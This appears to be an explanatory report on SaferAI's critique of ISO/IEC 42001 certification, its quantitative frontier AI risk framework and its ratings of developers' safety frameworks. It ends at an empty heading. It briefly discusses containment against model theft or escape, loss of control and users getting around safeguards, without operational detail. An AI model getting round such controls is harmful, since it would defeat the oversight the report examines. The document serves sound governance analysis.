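# SaferAI on ISO/IEC 42001 and the management of catastrophic AI risk

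## What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows and why SaferAI asks for more

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its work with artificial intelligence. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published it in December 2023. It is a management system standard, so it covers how an organisation sets policies, assigns roles, assesses risks, audits itself and improves. Better-known standards of the same kind deal with quality (ISO 9001) and information security (ISO/IEC 27001). An organisation can receive a certificate if an outside auditor confirms that it follows the standard.

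SaferAI is a nonprofit based in France that works on AI risk management and governance, according to the OECD's profile of its managing director, Henry Papadatos. SaferAI argues that developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, should show that the risk from those models stays below a stated limit.

A certificate of good management does not show that. This is either a fault in the standard or only a reason not to read too much into a certificate, depending on what the standard requires and what an auditor checks.

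### What the standard requires

ISO/IEC 42001 (ISO, 2023) applies to any organisation, of any size or type, that provides or uses AI products or services. The same clauses cover a hospital that buys an AI scheduling tool and a company that trains frontier models.

The organisation decides which of its activities the management system will cover. Top management writes an AI policy, assigns responsibilities and makes resources available. The work on risk comes to five tasks, though the standard does not prescribe the order in which an organisation puts them in place:

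1. The organisation sets its risk criteria, the terms by which it will tell acceptable risks from unacceptable ones.
2. It identifies risks that could help or hinder its AI objectives. It assesses the consequences for itself, for individuals and for societies, estimates the likelihood "where applicable", and determines a level for each risk.
3. It compares those levels with its criteria and decides which risks to treat first.
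4. It chooses treatments and the controls that they need, and checks its choice against Annex A, a list of reference controls on matters such as AI policy, roles and the assessment of impacts. It records the result in a "statement of applicability", with reasons for including some controls and leaving out others.
5. Designated managers approve the treatment plan and accept whatever risk remains.

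The organisation must also carry out an impact assessment of how an AI system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and societies, and use the results in its risk assessment. Later clauses require internal audits, reviews by top management and corrective action when the organisation finds that it has broken its own rules or the standard's.

### Who certifies, and what Anthropic's certificate covers

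Private certification bodies, not ISO, audit organisations against the standard and issue certificates, and accreditation bodies vet the certifiers. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, obtained its certificate in January 2025 from Schellman Compliance, which was accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board, an American body. Schellman's *ISO Certificate Directory* describes the firm as the first that the board accredited for this standard.

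The market was new then, and auditors had no dedicated standard until July 2025, when ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42006. It adds requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems to the general ones in ISO/IEC 17021-1. ISO (2025) presents it as a way to ensure that certifiers have the necessary competence and rigour, and BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), the British edition, points to the need for specific competence criteria in a new certification market. Accreditors can use the standard to assess certifiers. Better auditors make a certificate more reliable, but they are still auditing a management system.

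In its announcement, Anthropic (2025) called the certificate "independent validation" that it had "implemented a comprehensive framework to identify, assess and mitigate potential risks". It listed policies for ethical, secure and accountable development; testing and monitoring to verify that systems behave as intended; transparency towards users; and established roles and oversight. It hoped the certificate would further assure partners and the public of its commitment to safety. The announcement contains no claim about the size of the risk from any model. In it, Anthropic also treated its Responsible Scaling Policy as separate, earlier work on which the certification builds. That policy is a frontier safety framework, meaning a company's published account of which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when they appear.

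It is less clear how much of Anthropic's work the certificate covers. The announcement gives the scope only as "our AI management system" and refers readers to the company's Trust Center for the certificate. An Anthropic support article lists the standard among the credentials for its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the interface through which other companies build on its models, and sends readers with questions about consumer products elsewhere. Neither text says whether the certificate covers the training of new models. This matters for catastrophic risk, the risk of very large harm such as mass-casualty weapons or loss of human control over AI, because a management system that covered only the operation of finished products would be weak evidence about decisions made while the next model is in training.

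### Three kinds of standard and two meanings of risk

Standards that deal with risk differ in what they are for, and the word "risk" itself changes meaning between them.

| Kind of standard | Examples | What it covers | Meaning of "risk" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management system | ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation runs its AI work as a whole | Effect of uncertainty |
| Risk management guidance | ISO 31000; ISO/IEC 23894, which applies it to AI | How an organisation identifies, analyses, evaluates and treats risks of any sort | Effect of uncertainty on objectives |
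| Product safety | ISO/IEC Guide 51; ISO 14971, for medical devices | How to reduce the harm that a product can do | Combination of the probability of harm and its severity |

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), an October 2025 memo that compares companies' frontier safety frameworks with international standards, gives both definitions side by side. They differ more than they seem to. If risk is the effect of uncertainty on objectives, it can be good as well as bad, and the objectives are the organisation's own. The ways to treat a risk under ISO 31000 therefore include buying insurance against it, keeping it by informed decision, and even increasing it to pursue an opportunity. A developer that insures itself against lawsuits over an AI-assisted attack has treated a risk to its objectives without changing the expected number of victims.

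Under the safety definition, that insurance policy does nothing to reduce the risk. Under Guide 51, designers first make the product inherently safe, then add guards and protective devices, and only then rely on information for users. For this reason, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) takes its structure from ISO 31000 but gives priority to Guide 51 for content. It also replaces ISO 31000's term "risk treatment" with "risk mitigation" to exclude options that leave the harm unchanged. Malcolm Murray, SaferAI's head of research, made a related point in *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (AI Frontiers, 2025). He wrote that most risk management techniques were developed to protect a particular person or company, whereas society at large bears the harm if a terrorist uses an AI system to develop a bioweapon.

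ISO/IEC 42001 uses the broad definition of risk and ties the search for risks to the organisation's AI objectives. But it also requires the organisation to consider consequences for individuals and societies, and a note in the planning clause allows an organisation to adopt the definition from Guide 51. A frontier developer may therefore base its management system on the safety meaning of risk, but the standard doesn't require it to.

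### What SaferAI's people have written about the standard

SaferAI appears to have published nothing devoted to ISO/IEC 42001. Its people have written only a few sentences about the standard, all in longer works, two of which are joint papers with many outside authors.

The earliest relevant text dates from 2023, before ISO/IEC 42001 was published, and does not assess that standard. In it, Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder, compared responsible scaling policies, which Anthropic and others had just begun to promote, with ISO's guidance on risk management, chiefly ISO 31000. Campos called the ISO standards insufficient and reported that risk experts from fields such as medical devices thought them extremely weak, but he still preferred them to the scaling policies. Under the ISO standards, an organisation should at least define its risk criteria, look for risks systematically and bring each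 risk within the criteria, whereas the scaling policies started with particular capabilities without specifying how much risk was acceptable.

In February 2025 SaferAI published its own framework, *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos et al., 2025). It lists ISO/IEC 42001, ISO/IEC 23894 and OECD guidance on responsible business conduct as existing material that "could be drawn upon" for frontier AI. The mention of 42001 is brief and, if anything, favorable.

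The October 2025 memo, which has three SaferAI authors among its 23, omits ISO/IEC 42001 to keep its comparison focused, not to criticise the standard. Ziosi and colleagues explain that management system standards govern how an organisation runs its processes overall to meet its quality objectives, and that risk management is only one component of that.

The February 2026 paper *Open Problems*, three of whose 29 authors are from SaferAI, lists ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894 among standards that "primarily address narrow AI systems" and were largely developed before general-purpose AI emerged. Ziosi and colleagues note that being listed as an author does not imply endorsement of everything in the paper.

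James Gealy, who leads SaferAI's standardisation work, gave a podcast interview on safety standards in May 2026. The written summary, Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* (2026), covers risk modelling, benchmark saturation and the standards he edits, but does not mention ISO/IEC 42001.

### The argument in four premises

Anyone who wants SaferAI's case against relying on a certificate has to assemble it from the group's general position on risk and the text of the standard. It comes out roughly like this:

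1. A certificate attests to a process and not to a level of risk.
2. The organisation chooses its own risk criteria.
3. The standard was not written for frontier AI and sets no thresholds for catastrophic harm.
4. Safety in frontier AI requires showing that risk is below a stated limit.

So a certificate does not, by itself, show that a frontier model is safe enough. This follows from the difference between a process and a level of risk, if safety means keeping risk under a limit. Nor does earning a certificate guarantee that the process includes a suitable limit, because organizations choose their own criteria and the standard sets no thresholds. The demand for a stated limit is SaferAI's own, and its framework is designed to meet it. The other premises are about the standard, and readers can check them against its text.

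ISO defines conformity as the fulfilment of a requirement, and the standard's requirements on risk are to set criteria, run assessments, choose controls and keep records. Suppose that one developer accepts a one-in-a-hundred chance each year that its model contributes to a mass-casualty attack, and another accepts one in a million. Both could satisfy these requirements if they write their criteria down, compare their assessments with them and have managers accept the remaining risk. A company that had never tried to judge how serious its risks were, or had no rule for what to do about them, ought still to fail its audit. A certificate is therefore some evidence that a company has tried to judge its risks, but it does not show an outsider how serious they are or what level of risk the company accepts.

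A defender of the standard can reply that this undervalues process, because many failures are organisational. People miss a warning, nobody has the authority to act on it, or the budget for testing runs out. SaferAI cannot easily dismiss this reply, because its own framework has a governance component, with a named owner for each risk, board oversight and an independent audit function. A working management system would supply a good part of that. The October 2025 memo also found that most companies' safety frameworks are vague or say nothing about whether the people responsible for risk will have sufficient resources. ISO/IEC 42001 addresses this gap by making top management answerable for those resources.

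The reply establishes that good organisation is necessary, but even people who advise companies on AI governance don't call it sufficient. In *You Achieved ISO42001 Certification. Welcome to the Start Line*, Kavanagh (2026) uses the Grenfell Tower fire in London to describe a gap between compliance documents and real assurance about a system. He concludes that certification is the start of the work, and that standards and even laws are only inputs to safety.

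Under ISO/IEC 42001, the organisation sets its own risk criteria. It "shall establish and maintain AI risk criteria", and a note refers it to other standards for help in deciding how much risk it is willing to pursue or retain. It also draws the boundary of the management system, sets the objectives, and selects the controls. It must consider what its interested parties require, but it decides which of those requirements the system will address. Legal duties limit this freedom, since the AI policy must include a commitment to meet applicable requirements. The standard does not set a limit on catastrophic risk where the law has none.

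The objection to self-chosen criteria is strongest when other people bear the harm. Campos argued in 2023 that a company should not decide whether to increase catastrophic risk for society as a whole. But ISO 31000 also leaves the criteria to the organisation, and so does the draft European standard on AI risk management, which Gealy co-edits. According to StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management*, the draft requires objective criteria for risk acceptability "but does not specify acceptable risk levels". If self-chosen criteria disqualify 42001, they also disqualify a standard that SaferAI is helping to write. A narrower complaint is more defensible. The clause on risk criteria in 42001 does not require organisations to publish them, so the public may have no way of knowing what a certified developer regards as acceptable.

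**Fit with frontier AI.** The introduction to 42001 lists three features of AI that may call for special management: automated decisions that nobody can readily explain, systems built from data instead of hand-written rules, and systems that keep learning in use. Frontier models are built from data and their outputs are hard to explain, but the same is true of many narrower systems. Frontier models don't typically learn in use, and generally stay the same after release until the developer issues an update. A clearer sign of poor fit is that the organisation must determine its risks according to an AI system's domain, application context and intended use. This suits a tool for screening job applicants, but a general-purpose model has no single application, and Ziosi and colleagues note that it remains uncertain how its developer should set scope and context. The *Open Problems* paper finds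 a similar difficulty with roles. Under the standard, an organisation has to work out whether it is, for example, a provider, a producer or a customer of AI, but frontier companies are often several of these at once and their models are used inside other companies' products.

The standard's impact assessment covers societies as well as individuals, and foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. A frontier developer that took this clause seriously would therefore have to consider catastrophic harms, such as someone using its model to plan a biological attack. A note adds that an organisation can require a dedicated safety or security assessment where the context is critical. The clause's weakness is that it sets no level of harm at which a developer must hold back a model, and it lets the developer decide which outsiders, if any, may see the results it must document.

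Leaving out the numbers is also reasonable because experts do not yet agree on them. Roberts and Ziosi (2025), in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, see significant ambiguity about what to standardise for advanced AI, when, and who should do it. ISO reviews its standards every five years, so a threshold written into 42001 in 2023 would have been hard to revise as models changed.

The best defence of the standard is that it is a general frame for others to fill. Its introduction states that it avoids specific guidance on management processes, and suggests that organisations combine it with accepted frameworks, other international standards and their own experience. OECD guidance, for example, maps its own steps onto the clauses and Annex A controls of 42001. A frontier developer could do the same with SaferAI's framework by using a numerical limit on catastrophic risk as its risk criterion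 and the matching safeguards as its controls. Nothing in the clauses on risk prevents this, and the remark by Campos and colleagues that 42001 "could be drawn upon" fits this reading well.

The defence is stronger for the standard than for the certificate. An auditor who certifies against 42001 checks the frame, and the certificate would refer to the same standard whether the developer had filled that frame with a strict limit or a lax one. To tell the difference, an outsider needs to see the limit itself and evidence that the developer keeps to it.

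## SaferAI's framework: a stated limit on risk and safeguards measured against it

In SaferAI's framework, Campos and colleagues want a developer to state how much risk it will accept, work out which capabilities would take its models past that level, and keep its safeguards strong enough to prevent this. SaferAI also turned the framework into the rating scheme that *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* introduces. The framework has four parts: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the process. Much of this would be familiar to a company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The main addition is in analysis and evaluation, where SaferAI wants a level of risk with a probability attached.

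### Finding the risks and setting the limit

A developer starts with the risks that researchers have already described. It may leave one out only where scientists agree that the risk is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model, and it has to record why. This list will have gaps, so the developer also organises open-ended red-teaming, in which testers from inside and outside the company probe a model for dangers without a fixed list of what to look for. Campos and colleagues give the example of long context, a model's ability to take in a lot of text at once. A risk assessment may assume that a model can help a would-be bioterrorist only with what it learned in training. That assumption fails once the model can read a stack of papers supplied by the user.

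The developer then builds risk models, step-by-step accounts of how an AI model could lead to harm, with estimates for each step. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation do this with event trees, which follow the consequences of a starting event forward, and fault trees, which trace a failure back to its causes. Modeling every path is impossible, so the developer concentrates on the most severe and most probable ones.

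The analysis begins with a risk tolerance, a level of risk that the developer commits not to exceed. Ideally the tolerance combines probability and severity over a period, such as less than a given chance per year of causing a given amount of economic damage. Where severity is hard to measure, the developer may describe the harm in words and put a number only on its probability. One of the paper's examples is a limit of 10% per year on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

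Campos and colleagues think that regulators should set the tolerance through a democratic process, with aviation as the model. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing happen less than once per billion flight hours. Ziosi and colleagues report in the *Open Problems* paper that the British nuclear industry treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, the Centre for Future Generations' comparison of high-risk sectors, found that government agencies commonly define acceptable risk in other safety-critical industries.

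No regulator has played that role for frontier AI. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that AI technologists have filled the gap by deciding on risk tolerances themselves, contrary to long-established norms. SaferAI's stopgap doesn't remove that problem, because developers would still set their own tolerance until regulators act. But they would also have to document it, consult the public, and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries. This would be more open than current practice, in which developers accept some level of risk when they choose their safeguards but most outsiders cannot tell what it is.

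### Why two of the quantities fix the third

A test result doesn't give a yearly probability of disaster, so the framework translates the tolerance into things a developer can measure. A key risk indicator (KRI) is a measurable sign of how much risk a model poses, such as its score on a set of hacking tasks. A key control indicator (KCI) is a measurable sign of how well a safeguard works, such as how often users get around the model's restrictions each month. Each KRI threshold is paired with a KCI threshold, which the developer must meet once the model reaches the KRI threshold.

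The controls include containment measures, which prevent the model from being stolen or escaping, and deployment measures, such as input and output filters, which limit misuse and accidents after release. For models that could do serious harm, the developer also needs what Campos and colleagues call assurance processes, which provide positive evidence that the model will not do that harm. They noted in early 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated a process that gave strong guarantees of this for large language models.

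As an invented example, suppose a developer accepts at most a 10% chance per year that its model enables a specific attack, shutting down a city's water supply. In its risk model, attackers make 40 independent attempts a year, each with a 1% chance of success. Without safeguards, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. To reduce this to 10%, the safeguards must stop about 74% of the attempts, letting through only about 10.5 a year.

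Now suppose that a stronger model raises the chance of success to 2%. Only about 5.2 attempts can get through, and the safeguards must stop about 87%. Here a KRI, such as a test score, would tell the developer whether the chance of success is 1% or 2%, the share of attempts stopped is the KCI, and 10% is the tolerance. The calculation also works in other directions:

- If the best available safeguards stop 80% of attempts, eight get through, and the developer can stay within its tolerance only if each has no more than about a 1.3% chance of success.
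- If the developer releases the 2% model with those same safeguards, it has accepted a yearly risk of about 15%, whether or not it ever wrote that number down.

Campos and colleagues expect developers to face the 80% case most often. Few safeguards exist against the gravest risks, so once a developer has applied the best ones available, it can stay within a fixed risk tolerance only by limiting how capable its models become. They therefore want a developer to pause development if it cannot meet the required KCI threshold. Withholding release alone may not be enough, because someone could steal an unreleased model, and loss of control could happen during training.

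The paper gives an example closer to real practice, which it labels fictional. If a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, the developer must maintain a specified level of security to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%. The paper adds that such links are still difficult to establish with current methods.

### Work before training, and who answers for it

Campos and colleagues put most of the work in the planning phase, before the final training run, because a developer that left it until after training would face a long delay when commercial pressure to release is strongest. During planning, the developer can model the known risks, set its tolerance and both sets of thresholds, and use scaling laws, which relate computing power to performance, to predict which thresholds the new model will cross. It can then start early on safeguards that take a long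 time to build, such as secure storage for the model.

During training, the developer measures the KRIs repeatedly and continues the open-ended red-teaming. Testers should try as hard as a real attacker would, in order to estimate the most that a model could do, and independent third parties should vet the tests. After release, records of use and reports of real incidents can show that the risk models were too optimistic.

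The governance part of the framework sets out who makes these decisions. In addition to the risk owners, the board and the auditors, it calls for a chief risk officer, who advises and challenges the risk owners but owns none of the risks, so that the person questioning a launch isn't the one under pressure to make it. Internal auditors report to the board's audit committee, not to the teams they examine. The company also tells outsiders about incidents and the risks its products pose to society.

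### Nine models of AI-enabled cyberattacks

The framework needs numbers that nobody had in February 2025. Its authors acknowledged that current methods could not rigorously demonstrate that a given KCI threshold keeps risk below the tolerance. In December 2025 SaferAI published a first attempt to supply some of the numbers, for cybercrime and cyber espionage. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine risk models, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each estimates expected yearly damage in dollars as a product:

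*number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success*

To estimate the chance of success, they divided each attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' tactics. An attack succeeds only if every necessary step does, so they multiplied the probabilities of the steps, each conditional on the previous step succeeding. They first used crime data, case studies and threat reports to estimate a baseline without useful AI. A cybersecurity expert reviewed each model.

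Murray and colleagues then estimated how AI changes these numbers. As KRIs, they used Cybench and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software vulnerabilities that a model has to detect, exploit or patch. For each factor they asked, in effect, what would happen if attackers had an AI system able to solve tasks up to a certain difficulty. No data link a benchmark score to the number of successful intrusions into a company's network, so the answers had to come from judgement. An earlier pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), had relied on experts for the same reason.

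The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence in that range, then discussed their reasons and estimated again. A single model could require 50 estimates from each person, so the nine worked on only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight scenarios, the team had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. A computer simulation then drew many samples from the estimates to produce a range for the total risk.

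In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of October 2025 raised the expected damage above the baseline, and the largest proportional rise was in phishing. Systems able to solve every benchmark task would raise the risk further. No single factor explained the increases across scenarios. The phishing result should be read with particular care because neither benchmark tests the ability to manipulate people.

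In the other two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and state espionage, the estimated risk fell. The simulated experts predicted AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. But their ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which lowered the average, so part of the fall probably comes from the method.

The uncertainty was large even when humans made the estimates. Some experts who disagreed with the group gave suitably wide ranges, while others hardly adjusted theirs. Simulated and human experts both assessed only one scenario, and their probabilities for it were within 6% of each other on average. They differed much more on quantities such as the number of attackers, where the simulated estimates were up to 70% lower. Multiplied through the model, such differences produced gaps of more than tenfold in the estimated increase in total risk. Murray and colleagues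 advise against using the exact numbers for decisions and suggest the models are more useful for comparing risks and setting priorities.

The models' omissions matter as much to the framework as the width of their ranges. The models assume that attackers have full access to the AI system's dangerous capabilities, because determined attackers could get around most safeguards at the time. That may be realistic, but it means the models link KRIs to harm without estimating how much any safeguard reduces it. They also leave out new defences that potential victims might adopt, and their nine scenarios do not cover the total risk from cyberattacks. A developer could not yet use the models to calculate the equivalent of the 74% in the invented example.

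### Whether safety requires a stated limit

The fourth premise of the case against relying on a certificate is that a frontier developer must show that risk is below a stated limit. A developer or regulator can state a limit by deciding what harm is tolerable, which takes no forecasting. Showing that a model stays under the limit is much harder, because someone has to estimate the risk, and most of the objections are about that estimate.

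One objection is that probabilities of unprecedented events are guesswork. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of catastrophe from advanced AI, contrasts AI with industries where safety engineers usually have years or decades of data and detailed causal models. According to the review, frontier AI companies "have benchmarks" instead. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* adds that governments owe people a justification for restricting what they may do, and that a speculative probability is a poor one, especially if the restriction is costly.

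This objection is stronger for some risks than for others. Cybercrime happens every day, so an analyst can start from a baseline and ask what AI changes, but loss of control over an AI system has no such record. When a commenter on SaferAI's post *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* objected that both risks differ greatly from nuclear power, SaferAI agreed about loss of control but was less sure about cyberattacks. It said it was pursuing a "more qualitative" approach to loss of control. This is a significant concession because loss of control is among the catastrophic risks that the framework is supposed to keep under a limit.

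A number can also do harm by looking more reliable than it is. A board told that a risk is "below 1% a year" may ask fewer questions than one told that the risk is unknown and why. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, SaferAI's own researchers, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), warn of a "quantitative bias", the tendency to give numbers too much weight even when their accuracy is doubtful. They do not claim that quantitative estimates are more accurate than other kinds. Ziosi and colleagues likewise warn that a score can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision.

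In reply, SaferAI compares AI risk management today with nuclear safety before 1975, which also relied on qualitative judgement, and credits the later move to quantitative models with transforming the field. Murray and colleagues point out that aviation and nuclear power refined their methods over decades and learned from failures. On this view, the early numbers are valuable because people can correct them. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage. If real damage does not rise, analysts know they have something to review, whereas a prediction of "significant" harm is much harder to prove wrong.

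The reply works better for frequent harms than for rare ones. Analysts can check a forecast of ransomware losses every year, but checking forecasts of engineered pandemics in the same way would require a series of pandemics. The nuclear comparison is also weaker than it looks, because engineers design a reactor's parts and know what each one does, while AI developers don't have that knowledge of the systems they train. Touzet and colleagues acknowledge this difference. They also found that all five industries they studied, including nuclear power and aviation, combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against unacceptable events. They conclude that AI needs both, and that its opacity makes the guarantees hard to provide. A numerical limit would therefore meet only part of the standard used in those industries.

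Some of the remaining difficulties would persist even with better data. Ziosi and colleagues list several:

- **Measuring against a moving baseline.** Many developers ask how much risk a model adds compared with an earlier model or a competitor's. Each step can look small while the total keeps rising.
- **Adding risks up.** Economic losses, deaths and violations of rights have no obvious common unit, and it is unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable.
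- **Choosing between options.** Cost-benefit analysis copes badly with deep uncertainty and with harms that nobody can price.

The April 2026 version of the paper still lists as an open question how to define acceptance criteria in ways that are "meaningfully tied to harms".

Analysts have alternatives to a single probability. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, accepts that expert judgement may be the best evidence available but recommends further tools for handling uncertainty. Ziosi and colleagues mention robust decision making, which planners use for climate and disaster risks to test each option against many plausible futures and look for one that does acceptably well across them. The method's value for frontier AI is largely untested.

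Collman, Rogero and Brewer make a rather different case for numbers in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, an essay in a MIRI series whose authors speak only for themselves. They want companies that consider the chance of catastrophe acceptably low to quantify that belief in public, and predict that such beliefs "would prove poorly justified". They argue that good practice is to put a number on uncertainty "even if that number is itself a guess", and to include dangers nobody has thought of. The guesswork objection is much weaker here, because if a company can only guess at the odds of a disaster, the public has an interest in knowing that before the company goes ahead. But the argument supports disclosure more than it supports SaferAI's method, since a guess that reveals how little a company knows cannot also show that its model is safe.

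A limit can still be useful when the risk is uncertain, provided that the developer allows for the uncertainty by being more cautious. In the invented example, there might be 400 attempts a year instead of 40. Safeguards that stop 74% of them would then leave a yearly risk of about 65%, far above the 10% tolerance. A cautious developer would plan for 400 and stop about 97%, or hold the model back. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for a safety margin of this kind, and Ziosi and colleagues report that companies often leave it out. But setting a margin requires a credible worst case, and nobody has one for loss of control. A developer could therefore state a limit for that risk and still have no way to show that it was keeping to it.

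## How SaferAI rates AI companies and what the ratings show

SaferAI has rated AI companies since October 2024, and the ratings are its main evidence that current practice falls short of its framework. None of the twelve companies in its largest assessment had published the kind of limit the framework requires, which attaches a probability to a level of harm. The ratings also allow a direct comparison with ISO/IEC 42001, because one of the rated companies, Anthropic, is certified to that standard.

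### From 65 criteria to one score

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of the method. All six authors worked at SaferAI. They scored the frontier safety frameworks of twelve companies that had promised at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit to publish one. Six other companies had made the same promise but had not published a framework.

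The 65 criteria fall under the four parts of SaferAI's framework, and each part counts for a quarter of the total score. On each criterion, a company gets 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A score of 0% means the company's framework never mentions the practice, 50% means it describes a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% means it meets the criterion to the highest possible standard. A promise that the company "will" do something scores higher than a statement that it "may". Two researchers divided the first round of scoring between them, and two others checked the results. For every score, they published their reasons, any relevant quotations and a suggestion for improvement.

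Anthropic's score for risk tolerance shows how the numbers combine. Three criteria cover whether a company has defined its tolerance:

- Anthropic got 25% for defining it in words, because its policy implies a tolerance through its capability levels without stating one.
- It got 0% for attaching probabilities to harmful scenarios.
- It got 0% for a fully numerical tolerance, which combines probability and severity.

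The average is about 8%, and it makes up four-fifths of the score. The other fifth depends on how the company chose its risk tolerance, such as whether it consulted the public. Anthropic got 0% there too, so its score is 7%.

Full marks for setting a tolerance, instead of 7%, would have raised Anthropic's total by only about eight points, because this criterion carries 35% of the weight within analysis and evaluation, and so just under 9% of the whole. A company could set no tolerance and still, in principle, score close to 90%. The rating is a broad measure of risk management, so the total is weak evidence of whether a company has met SaferAI's central demand.

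### The scores from 2024 to 2026

The first edition rated six companies on a scale from 0 to 5. Chow (2024) reported in *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds* that Anthropic came first with 2.2, which SaferAI called "moderate". Elon Musk's xAI got 0 because, according to Siméon Campos, it had published almost nothing about risk management. Campos presented the ratings as a stopgap until governments do such assessments themselves.

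For the second edition, in July 2025, SaferAI introduced the 65 criteria. No company did better than "weak", as TIME reported.

| Company | October 2024 | July 2025 | Stelling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.2 out of 5, "moderate" | 35% | 34% |
| OpenAI | "Weak" | 33% | 33% |
| Meta | "Very weak" | 22% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | "Weak" | 20% | 20% |
| xAI | 0 out of 5, "very weak" | 18% | 16% |

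Anthropic and Google DeepMind both scored lower in July 2025 than in the first edition. Campos told TIME that Google DeepMind does some good safety research but makes few solid commitments in its policies. Anthropic had weakened its policy on insider threats, such as an employee helping to steal a model, days before releasing its Claude 4 models. Campos called this "very bad process".

That change probably explains only a small part of Anthropic's fall. Its earlier score of 2.2 out of 5 is 44%, nine points above the new score. Full marks on every criterion for protecting a model from theft would have added less than four points to Anthropic's total under the weights that Stelling and colleagues published. SaferAI had also narrowed what it assessed. In 2024 it considered everything a company had published, including research papers and reports on particular models, but it later considered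 only the frameworks. Comparing the two editions is therefore a poor way to tell whether Anthropic's risk management got worse.

The December 2025 paper, revised in March 2026, added seven companies. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, came third with 24%. Microsoft and Amazon each scored 18%, NVIDIA 16%, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. The median across all the rated companies was 18%.

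Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company that adopted the best existing practice on each criterion would score 51%, nearly three times the median. On 24 of the 65 criteria, the highest-scoring company was not one of the five leading developers. For example, Amazon had the most detailed security measures, and NVIDIA did the most to build awareness of risk into daily work. One possible reason is that companies with less advanced models can make ambitious promises more easily because they face less pressure to carry them out.

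| Part of the framework | Anthropic | OpenAI | Median | Best practice combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 26% | 32% | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation | 21% | 28% | 17% | 28% |
| Treating risks | 41% | 38% | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 49% | 35% | 20% | 75% |

Copying would help most with governance, where banks and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal auditors. It would help least with analysis and evaluation, the part that contains the stated limit. Some companies come close to giving half of the limit SaferAI wants. In its framework, xAI names a level of harm, more than a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain attacks, but not what probability of that harm it would accept. Stelling and colleagues suggest that good methods for analysis and evaluation may not exist yet. If so, the low scores partly reflect how immature the field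 is, and no company could raise them much by trying harder.

The paper also records some backsliding. In August 2025 xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. The third version of Google DeepMind's framework allows the company to justify releasing a model by comparing its risk with that of competitors' models. Neither company clearly justified its changes.

Anthropic made the largest revision in February 2026, with version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call it the policy's most significant update. Anthropic removed its commitment to pause unilaterally, this time with a long public explanation. The revised paper mentions the change but still scores the May 2025 version. In that version, the pause commitment earned 50% on a criterion with about 3% of the total weight, so losing all of that credit would lower Anthropic's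 total by less than two points, and someone who followed only the total could easily miss the change.

### A certified company with a "weak" rating

Anthropic obtained its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025, and SaferAI gave the company a "weak" rating six months later. Both judgements can be correct, because the certifier audited internal processes within a set scope, while SaferAI compared a public document with a demanding ideal.

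Anthropic's scores fit SaferAI's argument. It scored highest in governance, the area closest to what a management system standard covers. Stelling and colleagues credited it with a senior officer responsible for the policy, a trust outside the board that receives its safety reports, and a way for staff to report breaches anonymously. It scored lowest in analysis and evaluation, where a company would state how much risk it accepts. ISO/IEC 42001 leaves that decision to the company. Anthropic also commits to roughly yearly outside reviews of its policy, but limits them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". As with ISO/IEC 42001 certification, a reviewer could find that Anthropic had followed every step without judging whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

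None of this proves that the certificate is a poor guide to safety. Anthropic may have an unpublished numerical limit, and SaferAI would still give it 0% for that criterion. The certificate may also exclude the training of frontier models, in which case the auditor and SaferAI assessed different activities. A defender of certification could cite Anthropic's score, the highest of any company, in its favor, but that inference from a single case would be just as weak.

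The comparison shows only that a company can hold the certificate while its main public policy on catastrophic risk contains no limit that an outsider could check.

### How much the ratings can bear

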